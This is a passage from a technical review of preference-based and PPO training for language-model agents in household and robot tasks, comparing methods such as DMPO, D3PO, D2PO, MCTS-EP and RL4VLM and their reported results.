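Random events cause a related error, even when both attempts start from the same state. A robot may try a grasp that usually works and drop the cube, then try a worse grasp and happen to hold it, so the worse grasp becomes the preferred one in the pair. Collecting more pairs reduces the effect of luck, but the equation above is no longer exact.

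### DMPO's occupancy constraint

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that applying the one-reply solution separately at every step adds a β log Z(s) term each time. The sum of these terms differs between trajectories that pass through different situations, so the terms don't cancel. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues avoid this problem in their deterministic case because their equation includes the value of later steps. Shi and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest when the environment is random or the two trajectories in a pair have different starting points.

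The method, DMPO, instead keeps the agent's occupancy close to that of the reference model. Occupancy is how often the agent reaches situation s and takes action a there, with later steps discounted. These frequencies add up to 1 over all situation-action pairs, so a single constant Z normalises all of them.

Even if β log Z is constant, it fails to cancel when one trajectory has 12 steps and the other has 50, because it appears more times in the longer trajectory's sum. DMPO therefore divides each trajectory's discounted sum by the sum of its discount factors, so that β log Z counts exactly once in each, whatever its length, and the two terms cancel.

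The occupancy at a given step depends on every action up to that step. The first action therefore affects all T terms of the sum and the last action only one. Counting steps from t = 0, the resulting weight on each action's log-ratio is

φ(t, T) = (γᵗ − γᵀ) / (1 − γᵀ)

With γ = 0.9 and a ten-step trajectory, the first action has a weight of 1, the sixth 0.37 and the last 0.06. Even when γ is very close to 1, the last action of a 50-step trajectory has a weight of only about 1/50.

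Shi and colleagues argue that an occupancy constraint also reduces compounding errors, because it favours actions that lead back to familiar situations. But the final loss contains the same log-ratios as DPO with different weights. It can teach the agent to recover only if some recorded trajectory shows a recovery. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is also an approximation, because the occupancy that solves their problem may be one that no real agent can produce.

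DMPO was tested on two text-only language models with about 7 billion parameters each. The tasks were a simulated shopping site, the science experiments in ScienceWorld, and the text version of ALFWorld. When the rejected trajectories included repeated actions and meaningless words, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, but never by more than 0.025 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The largest difference favoured DPO. On ALFWorld's seen tasks, the agent built on Llama 2 succeeded 47.4 per cent of the time with DPO and 43.3 per cent with DMPO.

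Cleaning the data helped more than changing the loss. On ScienceWorld's seen tasks, switching from DPO to DMPO raised the Llama agent's average reward from 0.601 to 0.619, and removing the noisy rejected trajectories raised it to 0.724. As the noisy trajectories grew longer, DPO's results fell quickly while DMPO's stayed fairly steady.

### Which action gets the credit

The trajectory-wise loss gives every action in a pair the same gradient weight, so each pair pushes up the probability of all the actions in the better trajectory and pushes down the probability of all those in the worse one. An action that makes no difference to the outcome should appear about equally often in better and worse trajectories, so these pushes roughly cancel over many pairs. Credit assignment therefore depends on having enough varied pairs. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the weakness of this approach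 in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*: a single mistake in a long chain of reasoning leads DPO to penalise the whole chain.

D3PO compares single steps instead. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, developed it for image generators, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. People can judge only the finished image, and training on the whole sequence at once would have needed more than 100 gigabytes of graphics memory. D3PO therefore replaces the total reward with an action value, Q(s, a), the return expected after taking action a in situation s. The margin for step i becomes

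β log(π(aᵢ⁺|sᵢ⁺) / π_ref(aᵢ⁺|sᵢ⁺)) − β log(π(aᵢ⁻|sᵢ⁻) / π_ref(aᵢ⁻|sᵢ⁻))

This gives a separate loss for every step, on the assumption that each action in the preferred sequence is better than the action at the same position in the rejected one. Yang and colleagues compare this to game-playing programs that credit every move in a won game and blame every move in a lost one.

The derivation of D3PO also leaves out the normalising term for each situation. At the first step these terms cancel, because both sequences start from the same situation, but later situations differ and the terms may not cancel. D3PO still did almost as well in the image experiments as methods that trained on the numerical reward. But image sequences all have the same length, so step 9 is the same stage of the process in both sequences of a pair. In a kitchen, one agent may be opening the fridge at step 9 while the other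 is still looking for the mug. Jiao and colleagues nevertheless used this derivation for TCPO's loss, which concentrates on the agent's written thoughts.

Memory alone is not a decisive reason to split a trajectory. A program can first compute the whole margin without storing gradients, which determines the gradient weight, and then process the actions one at a time using that weight. This gives the same result as processing the whole trajectory at once, but takes some extra computation.

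A single-step comparison is better justified when both actions start from the same situation, because they share the same past and the normalising term cancels. *Agentic-DPO* takes a situation from an expert demonstration, samples four actions from the current model, and pairs the expert's action with a different valid one that the model is likely to choose. The method still assumes that the expert's choice was better. When searching for a mug that could equally well be in cabinet 2 or drawer 1, for example, the model would learn a preference that has no basis in the task.

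A middle option is to compare attempts by stage. *STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) divides robot trajectories into stages such as reaching, grasping, moving and placing, and compares attempts at a stage only if the preceding stage succeeded. This assumes that the stage boundaries are in the right places and that each failure is caused in the stage where it appears. The second assumption would be wrong if, for example, a poor grasp made the object slip during the move.

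To test these assumptions, suppose an agent finds the mug, chills it and carries it to the cabinet, but puts it in the wrong place on its twentieth and last action. Suppose also that the successful trajectory in the pair took a different route through the kitchen.

| What the pair compares | Assumption about credit | Correct actions pushed down |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories | Irrelevant actions even out over many pairs | 19 |
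| Matching steps, as in D3PO | Every step of the success beats its counterpart | 19 |
| Stages | The failure began in the placing stage | 3, if placing took four actions |
| Two actions in the final situation | The label is right for this one choice | 0 |

The first two rows have the same count but behave differently as training continues. The trajectory-wise loss has a single margin, so once that margin is large, the gradient on all 20 actions shrinks together. D3PO has a separate margin for each step, so it keeps lowering the probability of a correct action until that step's margin is large. DMPO would handle this example badly because it gives its lowest weight to the one wrong action.

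If the successful trajectory had instead shared the first 19 actions and situations, the trajectory-wise loss and D3PO would both train the model correctly, because the identical actions would cancel and only the last choice would affect the model. If a simulator can save and restore its state, researchers can create such pairs by returning to a late point in an episode and trying another action.

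For robots, the limited evidence favours labelling whole trajectories over labelling each step. Using OpenVLA throughout, *GRAPE* reports 50.3 per cent success over 30 real-robot tasks with its trajectory-wise loss, 39.3 per cent with step-wise DPO and 32.3 per cent with SFT alone. In simulation, the trajectory-wise loss beat step-wise DPO by 33 per cent in relative terms. A fairly reliable label for an episode can evidently be more useful than doubtful labels for its steps, but the comparison doesn't include pairs that branch from a shared situation.

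### Falling likelihood

As the example with log-ratios of −5 and −8 showed, the DPO loss can improve while the better reply becomes less probable, provided the worse reply's probability falls by a larger factor. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probability of both replies towards zero.

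The cause is easiest to see in one small update. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the better and worse replies with respect to the model's parameters. DPO moves the parameters in the direction g⁺ − g⁻, which changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

better reply: |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻

worse reply: g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|²

difference between them: |g⁺ − g⁻|²

The difference in log-probability between the two replies can't shrink, but the better reply can lose probability if the gradients overlap enough. For example, if |g⁺| = 1, |g⁻| = 2 and g⁺·g⁻ = 1.6, the better reply's log-probability changes by −0.6 and the worse one's by −2.4. Their difference grows by 1.8, so the loss falls.

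Similar replies tend to have overlapping gradients. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single update in favour of one reply also made close paraphrases of it more probable, but hardly changed the probability of unrelated replies. The same effect can make a better reply less probable when training lowers the probability of a similar worse one. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the conditions under which this happens. In its training curves, the better reply's log-probability typically rises slowly and then declines, while the worse reply's falls throughout.

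Agents are exposed to this problem because their commands often differ by one word, as in "go to fridge 1" and "go to toaster 1". When both commands lose probability, other replies gain it, and some of those may be inadmissible. *LeanPO* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about video, argues that repetitive frames make the displacement worse. The same could apply to an agent whose camera view barely changes between steps.

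Some decline in the log-probability of the better replies is normal, however. For replies sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio equals minus a KL divergence, so it starts at zero and can only fall as the model changes. Roughly the same holds for the better replies if the SFT model has already learned to imitate them. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also link the decline to the choice of reference model. A steep fall is a warning sign when it comes with more inadmissible commands or a lower success rate. The margin alone doesn't reveal such a fall, so the training log should record the log-probabilities of the better and worse replies separately.

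A common remedy is to add a supervised term that rewards imitation of the better reply:

loss = −log σ(m) − λ log π(a⁺|s)

Another paper called *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two early preference methods, SLiC-HF and RRHF, that combine a ranking loss with such a term. In the gradient example, with β = 0.1 and a gradient weight of 0.43, any λ above about 0.026 would stop the better reply's probability from falling. However, the model also learns to imitate any flaws in the better trajectory, including pointless moves.

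More recent work changes the optimisation. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that the probabilities of both the better and worse replies fell in a language model with 410 million parameters, and adds a gate to the gradient. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance from the reference model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) looks for small parameter changes that make the better reply more likely and the worse one less likely, so that pairs of similar replies can still contribute to training. This work concerns the stability of language models' replies and does not show that an agent completes more tasks.

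### A large margin and a flat success rate

With long trajectories, the margin can become large before the agent has learned much. Suppose a success and a failure have 50 actions each, and training raises every log-ratio in the success by 0.5 and lowers every one in the failure by 0.5. Each action's probability has changed by a factor of only about 1.6, but the summed log-ratios of the two trajectories now differ by 50. With β = 0.1, the margin is 5 and the gradient weight is 0.007, so this pair has almost no further effect on training. The one action that decided the outcome may have changed no more than the other 99.

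In the logs, the loss approaches zero and the model ranks nearly every pair correctly, while success in the simulator stays flat. Averaging the log-ratios over each trajectory, as Xu and colleagues do when they write out the trajectory-wise loss, delays this. In the same example, the averages differ by 1, so the margin is 0.1 and the gradient weight is still 0.475. A value of β that suited the sum has a much weaker effect on each action when applied to the average, so the researcher has to tune β again.

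The margin also grows quickly if the pairs are too easy. A model can learn to avoid episodes that repeat "look" 50 times without learning where to find a mug, which may partly explain why Shi and colleagues gained so much by removing such trajectories. *Agentic-DPO* goes further and selects a wrong action that the current model is likely to take. It skips a step if none of the sampled actions is both valid and different from the expert's, so that training doesn't depend on differences in formatting or the order of arguments.

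This advice conflicts with the advice on falling likelihood, because the most informative pairs are often the most similar. A sensible compromise is to keep pairs whose replies make different decisions, drop those that differ only in wording, and monitor the better reply's probability.

### Stale pairs

DPO's original recipe samples both replies from the reference model, so the pairs reflect the model's behaviour at the start of training but not after it improves. Suppose the SFT model often carried the warm mug to the toaster. After a few hundred updates, it puts the mug in the fridge but doesn't take it out again. Training on the stored pairs still discourages going to the toaster, but none of the pairs includes the new mistake.

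A dataset from another model has this problem from the start. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference model to imitate the preferred replies, which reduces the initial mismatch with the data but can't prevent later drift. Xiao and colleagues conclude from their survey that offline DPO generally does worse than online methods and is sensitive to noisy labels and unfamiliar prompts.

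A researcher can detect stale data by running the current model on a small set of tasks, forming new pairs from those episodes and computing the margins without training on them. If the model ranks 95 per cent of the stored pairs correctly but does little better than chance on the new ones, more training on the stored pairs is unlikely to help. Very low probabilities for the stored worse replies also suggest stale data, because they mean the model has already stopped making those mistakes.

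The direct remedy is iterative DPO, which keeps collecting pairs from the current model. *GRAPE* reports that over several rounds in SimplerEnv, success rose by 17.5 points on familiar tasks and by 9 to 21 points on three tests of generalisation, with smaller gains in later rounds. These gains reflect the combined effect of fresher data, more data and more training, so they don't show how much staleness alone had lowered success.

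*Agentic-DPO* samples new wrong actions from the current model in each round, but still takes the situations from expert demonstrations. The training data therefore reflects changes in the model's choices but leaves out situations that only the model's own mistakes would lead to. DAgger covers such situations in imitation learning.

The reference model can also become out of date. In their experiments with human feedback, Yang and colleagues used the model from each round of training as the reference for the next. The log-ratios then restart at zero, so β limits how far the model moves within each round but not over the whole run. After many rounds, the model can be far from the original SFT model, so a researcher who wants to preserve the SFT model's other abilities has to test them separately.

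Refreshing the pairs removes much of the convenience of offline DPO, because each round needs new rollouts, a way to judge them and, for the trajectory-wise loss, repeated attempts from the same starting state.

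## Collecting preference pairs for embodied tasks

Rollouts are the resource-intensive part of refreshing preference pairs, so some methods avoid them by asking the model only for its next action, without executing it. Others search many possible continuations in a simulator or have a person take over when a robot fails. TCPO, which ranks finished episodes, falls between these two groups in the effort it requires. The source of the pairs also affects how to interpret a gain over SFT, because the extra data often improves the model even without a preference loss.

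### Expert actions and the model's likely mistakes

*Agentic-DPO*, which pairs each expert action with a likely mistake by the current model, needs only stored demonstrations. The experiments cover software agents, with no embodied tasks: calling tools (StableToolBench), serving a shop's customers (τ-bench retail) and using web pages (Mind2Web). The demonstrations supply 3,786 expert steps for each of the first two benchmarks and 7,362 for Mind2Web. The base models are versions of Qwen3.5, an open-weight language model, with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The largest had these success rates:

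| Training | Tool use | Customer service | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.5% | 21.7% | 45.6% |
| SFT on varied demonstrations | 92.2% | 23.8% | 52.4% |
| *Agentic-DPO* | 94.1% | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| GRPO | 88.6% | 40.0% | not run |

The second row uses copies of the demonstrations that keep the expert's decision but change the command format, the tool names or the earlier conversation. *Agentic-DPO* trains on the same variations. These variations account for 13.7 points of its 15.6-point gain over SFT in tool use, but only 2.1 points of its 19.7-point gain in customer service, where the preference pairs evidently mattered much more.

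GRPO did about as well in customer service, where the 1.4-point gap is within the variation between runs. It did worse in tool use, where all four rollouts in a group often had the same result, which makes every advantage in the group zero. ETO, which compares whole trajectories, averaged only 20.9 per cent in customer service with the 9-billion-parameter model and varied widely between runs. By contrast, *GRAPE* found that comparing trajectories worked better than comparing steps on robots.

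In customer service, a training step took 1.6 times as long with *Agentic-DPO* as with SFT, and 13.6 times as long with GRPO. *Agentic-DPO* explains the 1.6 only by the extra computation on the wrong action, so the figure may not include the time spent sampling that action. Neither figure accounts for how many training steps each method needed.

The method still depends on SFT. Without it, the 2-billion-parameter model scored zero in tool use because a program could not parse any of its commands.

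### Reasoning that the model grades itself

A model can also label its own output. In *Structured Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Long-Horizon Task Planning*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-VL 7B write five chains of reasoning, each ending in an action, for the same image, instruction and history. The model then graded each chain from 0 to 1 on how well it fitted the task and earlier steps, how well it used the image, and its overall quality.

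The chain with the highest overall grade is preferred. If several tie, the method picks the one whose action appears most often among the five chains. The rejected chain may have worse reasoning, a different action, or both. Including well-reasoned chains with different actions among the rejected ones is meant to stop the model from improving its prose at the expense of its decisions.

Grading needs no rollouts, although it still requires a source of images and histories. But the grade doesn't test whether the action works. If the grading model mistakes a bowl for a mug, it may give high marks to careful reasoning about the wrong object.

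Training begins with tasks that take fewer than 10 actions and adds longer ones in three further stages, the last with tasks of more than 30 actions. Each stage repeats some earlier tasks so that the model doesn't forget them. In VirtualHome, a household simulator, this curriculum raised average success from 13.6 to 16.8 per cent.

After training, the model's score rose from 12.0 to 16.8 per cent in VirtualHome and from 10.5 to 15.4 per cent in Habitat, another household simulator. Liang and colleagues include no SFT baseline, so these gains can't be compared with the others in this section.

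The untuned model solved 14.6 per cent of the Habitat tasks when prompted to reason step by step. The published rates imply that the trained model solved only one more task, completing 4 of the 35 short tasks instead of 3. Both solved 18 of the 36 easiest tasks and none of the longer ones. The gain was larger in VirtualHome, where the trained model solved 39 of 218 tasks and the prompted model solved 28. Most of the extra successes were on the easier tasks, and only one of the 46 longest was solved.

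### An expert that reads the scene as text

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Embodied Multi-Modal Agent trained by an LLM from a Parallel TextWorld*, used the text version of ALFWorld to supply an expert for EMMA, a VLM that sees only images. EMMA runs an episode, and a program turns the simulator's record of each scene into text, including the visible objects, their positions and what the agent is holding. OpenAI's language model text-davinci-003 reads the text and chooses an action.

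The language model's action is preferred to EMMA's at every step. After an attempt, the language model also comments on EMMA's mistakes, and those comments go into its own prompt for later attempts. The method is DAgger with the DPO loss in place of the usual imitation loss.

A pair has no effect if the expert and EMMA choose the same action. Training therefore concentrates on disagreements, whereas imitation would also reinforce actions that EMMA already gets right.

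EMMA is built on InstructBLIP, an open VLM. After imitation training on 170,000 demonstrations from a rule-based expert, InstructBLIP succeeded in 22 per cent of the 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks. EMMA succeeded in 82 per cent, even though its training changed only the layer that passes visual features to the language model. When people wrote the instructions in their own words, InstructBLIP's success rate was 1 per cent and EMMA's was 68 per cent.

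The 60-point gain combines the effects of several changes. EMMA learned from its own episodes, had a different expert, benefited from comments on earlier mistakes and made repeated attempts. To isolate the effect of the preference loss, Yang and colleagues also trained a version with the ordinary imitation loss, which improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower success rate. Removing the comments also lowered the success rate substantially.

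Their main comparison doesn't include PPO. They expected reinforcement learning to do poorly because many subgoals are hard to define, which would leave the agent with a sparse reward. However, ALFWorld does report progress, which Zhai and colleagues later used to reward subgoals during PPO.

EMMA's training needs a rollout for every attempt and a language-model query for every step. It also needs an accurate text description of the scene. A simulator can generate this description from its own records, but a robot would need another system to identify the objects and their positions.

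### One search step in D2PO

A simulator also lets researchers try several actions from the same situation. *World Modeling Makes a Better Planner* (Wang, Fei and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to collect pairs for D2PO (dual preference optimisation), which trains a VLM both to choose actions and to predict their results. The search runs in AI2-THOR, the household simulator that also renders ALFWorld's scenes.

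In one published example, the goal is "Place a cooked apple inside the fridge". The agent has found the apple, picked it up and found the microwave. Qwen2-VL-7B, a VLM, proposes five next actions. GPT-4o rates each from 0 to 5 for how much it helps the task, and the simulator gives it 5 if the action is possible or 0 if it isn't. The search continues from actions whose two scores average at least 3.75.

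In the table below, "open microwave" and "find fridge" come from the published example. The other candidates and all the scores are invented.

| Candidate | GPT-4o's score | Simulator's score | Average | Continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Find plate | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Find fridge | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | No |
| Put down apple (the microwave is closed) | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | No |
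| Slice apple (the agent has no knife) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | No |

An impossible action can average at most 2.5, so it never passes the cut-off. A possible action needs a rating of at least 2.5 from GPT-4o to pass. Wang and colleagues say the cut-off removes possible actions rated below 2, but their formula also removes those rated between 2 and 2.5.

The simulator now carries out "open microwave" and "find plate" in separate branches, and the search samples five more actions from each new situation. If the first branch eventually gets the cooked apple into the fridge, the program traces this path back to the start and marks "open microwave" as the better action at this step. Any of the other candidates can serve as the worse action, and the published pair uses "find fridge".

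Each reply in the pair also includes the model's reasoning. The better reply explains that the apple has to go into the microwave before the fridge. The worse reply says the agent already has the apple and should look for the fridge next, which skips the cooking.

The same step produces a second pair, for predicting results. The model receives the current image and the action "open microwave", and must describe the result. The agent is holding the apple in both descriptions. In the preferred one, the microwave is open with a blue plate inside. In the rejected one, the fridge is in view with a temperature display reading −15. GPT-4o wrote such descriptions from the simulator's records and images.

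This example teaches the model that opening the microwave doesn't take the agent to the fridge. But the model's input may contain no evidence of the blue plate while the door is closed, so part of the preferred answer could be a guess. In the action pair, "Find plate" would count as worse even if it led to success a few steps later, because the method doesn't require a rejected action to fail.

### What D2PO gained over SFT

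Wang and colleagues evaluated the models on VoTa-Bench, their own benchmark, which has 549 household tasks in familiar rooms and 646 in new ones. The search produced about 4,500 examples for SFT and 15,000 for preference training. The middle column shows results for DPO on the action pairs alone.

| Base model | SFT: familiar / new | DPO: familiar / new | D2PO: familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 44.6% / 50.8% | 53.9% / 57.6% | 58.1% / 61.5% |
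| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 41.4% / 48.1% | 49.5% / 58.8% | 54.8% / 61.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 43.0% / 50.3% | 46.1% / 52.3% | 51.2% / 57.6% |

This is a fairly good test of preference training, because the SFT model had already learned from successful paths found by the same search. The action pairs added 2 to 11 points, and predicting results added another 3 to 5. GPT-4o, which rated the candidate actions, can evidently help to select them even though it succeeded in only 14.4 per cent of familiar-room tasks when it acted without examples.

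The paper's headline gain of 31.4 per cent over SFT is a relative figure, averaged across the two 7-billion-parameter models in familiar rooms. Each model improved by about 13.5 percentage points there. Success levelled off or declined slightly as the preference set grew towards 50,000 samples. Wang and colleagues did not run PPO or GRPO.

### Repeated search and training in MCTS-EP

*MCTS-EP* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates an action's value by continuing the episode from it. A continuation scores 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it partly completes it and 0 if it fails. The search uses these scores to update the estimated values of the actions that led to them. When two actions start from the same situation, the method labels the one with the higher estimated value as preferred.

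The model first imitates successful paths from the search and then trains on the preference pairs. The improved model guides the next search, so both kinds of data reflect its current behaviour. But the estimated values can be noisy. Xu and colleagues used only three simulations in their timing test, and with so few, one lucky continuation can decide which action is preferred.

Qwen2-VL-7B succeeded in 53 per cent of tasks in the visual version of ALFWorld when trained on expert demonstrations alone. Training it to imitate successful search paths raised this to 87 per cent. Adding preference pairs left the success rate at 87 per cent but cut the average number of steps from 11.8 to 9.9.

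All of the gain in success therefore came from imitating what the search found. In D2PO, by contrast, preference pairs improved a model that had already imitated the successful paths. One possible reason for the difference is that repeated rounds of imitation had left MCTS-EP with few tasks for the pairs to improve. Preference training did help MCTS-EP on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, raising average reward from 0.68 to 0.81.

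The only PPO result, a reward of 0.64, is also on WebShop. Xu and colleagues took it from earlier work that used Llama 2 7B, while their own text experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. The difference between 0.64 and 0.81 therefore combines the effects of the model, the search and the training method.

The comparison between MCTS-EP and EMMA also needs care. The MCTS-EP paper points out that EMMA needed several attempts to reach 82 per cent, while MCTS-EP reached 87 per cent in one. It also compares MCTS-EP's average of 9.9 steps with EMMA's 19.5, but the two averages appear to treat failures differently. EMMA's average seems to count a failure as 30 steps, since agents that never succeeded average exactly 30. MCTS-EP's seems to leave failures out, since even versions with many failures have very low averages. Leaving out EMMA's failures too would lower its average to about 17.

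### People who take over from a failing robot

On a real robot, it is hard to try two actions from exactly the same situation. Xia, Yang and colleagues therefore label individual actions as good or bad instead of collecting pairs (*Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, 2025).

A person watches the robot and takes over with a hand controller when it gets into difficulty. The ten actions before the takeover are labelled bad. The human corrections, the robot's other actions and the original demonstrations are labelled good. Xia and colleagues recorded their real-robot demonstrations at 20 actions a second, and at that rate ten actions last half a second. If the person reacts more slowly than that, the original mistake could fall before those ten actions and be labelled good.

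The training loss is based on Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a preference method that learns from actions labelled individually as good or bad. The loss pushes the log-ratio between the model's and the reference model's probabilities above a threshold for good actions and below it for bad ones. The threshold is the KL divergence between the two models, so each label can be used without a matching action from the same situation.

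Xia and colleagues also adjust the weight of each action because the robot's tokens stand for positions on a numerical scale. Choosing 101 instead of 100 is a much smaller error than choosing 200, but an ordinary token loss does not distinguish between them. Their method gives more weight to good actions that the model gets badly wrong and to bad actions that it still nearly reproduces.

They started from OpenVLA models trained on demonstrations and collected 50 human-assisted episodes for each of four tasks in RoboMimic, a simulated manipulation benchmark. Average success was:

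| Training after SFT | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 40.5% |
| DAgger | 39.0% |
| DPO | 37.0% |
| Trajectory-wise loss from *GRAPE* | 41.5% |
| KTO | 43.5% |
| KTO with adjusted weights | 48.0% |

The DPO result is a poor test of human corrections as preference pairs because its worse actions came from adding random noise to the model's predictions, so the model never learned from the robot's real mistakes. The differences between the better methods are also uncertain. If each task had 50 trials, each average would have a standard error of about 3.5 points from chance alone, so the 4.5-point gap between the two KTO methods could easily be noise.

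The same approach helped a real robot fit a square part onto a stick. After 20 human-assisted episodes, its success rate rose from 65 to 85 per cent (from 13 to 17 successes in 20 trials). With the stick in new positions, the rate rose from 25 to 55 per cent. DAgger left the rate at 65 per cent in the original set-up and lowered it to 10 per cent with the new positions.

Xia and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is unstable for large VLAs, but their main comparison has no PPO or GRPO baseline. Their method needs relatively few episodes, but a person has to watch every one and be ready to step in.

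### Search costs missing from efficiency claims

The efficiency gains claimed for both search methods are in the trained agent's behaviour. When the agent takes more steps than the expert, D2PO's measure multiplies each success by the expert's number of steps divided by the agent's. Wang and colleagues report a 33.0 per cent improvement over SFT on this measure. Most of this improvement comes from the agent succeeding more often. For Qwen2-VL 7B in familiar rooms, the efficiency score was 90 per cent of the success rate after SFT and 92 per cent after D2PO, so successful episodes became only slightly more direct.

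Finding D2PO's pairs could take much more computation than one would expect from its 15,000 samples. In a 12-step task with five candidate actions at each situation, the search rates and tests 60 actions if one candidate passes the cut-off each time. If two pass and the search never merges identical situations, it rates and tests 20,475. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation that GPT-4o requires, but they don't report how many actions the search tried.

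Xu and colleagues report that, with a text model, a search took four minutes per ALFWorld task on two A100 GPUs and produced 28 preference pairs. At that speed, searching all 3,553 training tasks once would take almost ten days, and each new round of training needs another search. They don't report how many rounds or rollouts they used, and the reduction from 11.8 to 9.9 steps doesn't account for the searches.

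PPO papers usually count every environment step used in training. A fair comparison would count every simulator action taken during a search, including those on failed branches, and would report queries to outside models separately.

The table summarises the evidence. Gains are in percentage points and refer to the same benchmark as the SFT result.

| Method | What counts as better | Data collected | Base model | Gain over SFT | PPO or GRPO baseline |
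|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic-DPO* | Expert's action over a likely mistake | 3,786 to 7,362 expert steps per benchmark; no rollouts | Qwen3.5 2B, 4B and 9B | 15.6 to 19.7 for the 9B model | GRPO on two of three benchmarks |
| Structured Preference Optimization, by Liang and colleagues | Reasoning with the higher self-assigned grade | Five replies per prompt; number of pairs not reported | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | No SFT baseline; 4.8 to 4.9 over the untuned model | None |
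| EMMA, by Yang and colleagues | Text expert's action over the VLM's | One pair for each step of each rollout | InstructBLIP | 60, with repeated attempts | None in the main comparison |
| D2PO, by Wang and colleagues | Action on a successful search path over its alternatives, and its result over theirs | 15,000 preference samples; search steps not reported | Qwen2-VL 7B, LLaVA-1.6 7B, Llama 3.2 11B | 8.2 to 13.5 in familiar rooms | None |
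| MCTS-EP, by Xu and colleagues | Action with the higher search value | 28 pairs per task in a timing test; total rollouts not reported | Qwen2-VL 7B for visual tasks | 34 over SFT on expert data; 0 from adding preference pairs | PPO on WebShop only, from earlier work |
| Human corrections, by Xia and colleagues | Good and bad labels from the timing of human takeovers | 50 human-assisted episodes per simulated task; no pairs | OpenVLA | 7.5 in RoboMimic | None in the main comparison |

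## Training with PPO on environment rewards

PPO needs neither preference pairs nor an expert to label them. Zhai and colleagues were among the first to train a whole VLM with PPO on multi-step tasks. Later papers call their method RL4VLM and use it as a baseline, and many newer methods fix one of its weaknesses.

### The RL4VLM loop

Training starts from an SFT version of LLaVA-1.6, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters. Each environment step follows the loop shown earlier for the mug task, in which the model receives a prompt, then writes its thoughts and an action. If the reply contains no usable action, the program substitutes a random legal one. The program stores the observation, the reply, the reward and the probability the model gave to its reply.

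PPO collects data for 1,024 steps in ALFWorld and makes four passes over it to update the model. It then discards the data and collects more with the updated model. The ALFWorld runs lasted 5,000 steps, so the model went through only about five rounds of collecting and updating.

The random choice of action can lead PPO to reinforce nonsense. If the model writes a garbled reply in front of the fridge and the randomly chosen action happens to be right, PPO makes garbled text more probable, because the stored probability is that of the garbled reply. This is another reason to begin with an SFT model, whose replies rarely require the random choice.

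### Why the thoughts swamp the action

PPO compares an action's probability before and after an update. A VLM that writes text doesn't directly output a probability for an action such as "go to fridge 1", so the program calculates one from the tokens. It sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the reply, which contains the model's thoughts as well as the action. In ALFWorld, Zhai and colleagues measured an average log-probability of −20.3 for the thoughts and −0.4 for the action. The thoughts therefore account for 98 per cent of the total, although the environment receives only the action.

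They therefore multiply the thoughts' part by a weight w between 0 and 1:

log π(a|s) ≈ w × log π(thoughts|s) + log π(action|s, thoughts)

With w = 0.3, the estimate is 0.3 × (−20.3) − 0.4, or about −6.5, instead of −20.7. Zhai and colleagues set w to 0.2 in ALFWorld and 0.5 in the card tasks.

The thoughts still make up 94 per cent of −6.5, but the weight reduces the effect of a change in their wording. Suppose an update raises the log-probability of the thoughts by 0.5, spread over dozens of tokens, and leaves the action's unchanged. Without the weight, the whole reply counts as e^0.5, or 1.65, times as probable as before. With w = 0.3, the figure is 1.16. PPO typically stops rewarding increases beyond a factor of 1.2, so without the weight a slight rewording would exceed that limit before the action's probability had changed at all.

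If w is too small, the thoughts get almost no training. On the number-line task, RL4VLM learned well with w between 0.3 and 0.5 and failed at 0.1 or below and at 0.7 or above.

### The clipped objective

Let ρ be the probability of the action under the model in training, divided by its probability under the model that collected the data:

ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

PPO maximises the average of

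min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage and the clip function moves ρ to the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The table works through four cases with ε = 0.2, a common choice.

| Advantage | ρ | ρA | Clipped version | Smaller of the two | Effect on the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Training keeps raising its probability |
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | No further push |
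| −2 | 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | No further push |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Training keeps lowering its probability |

In the second and third rows, the clipped value doesn't change when ρ changes slightly, so the gradient is zero. The objective takes the smaller value so that PPO can reverse changes like the one in the last row, where a bad action has become more probable, perhaps as a side effect of another update.

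Clipping removes the incentive to move ρ further past the limit, but ρ can still move because updates for other examples change the same parameters. Clipping also limits change only within each round, because π_old becomes the latest model after every round, whereas DPO normally keeps its reference model fixed. A long PPO run can therefore drift far from the SFT model, and many implementations add a KL penalty to slow this drift.

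### Spreading credit over fifty steps

The advantage comes from the critic, which predicts the future reward V(s) from each situation. In RL4VLM, the critic is a small three-layer network that reads the VLM's internal representation. After each step, it has a prediction error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

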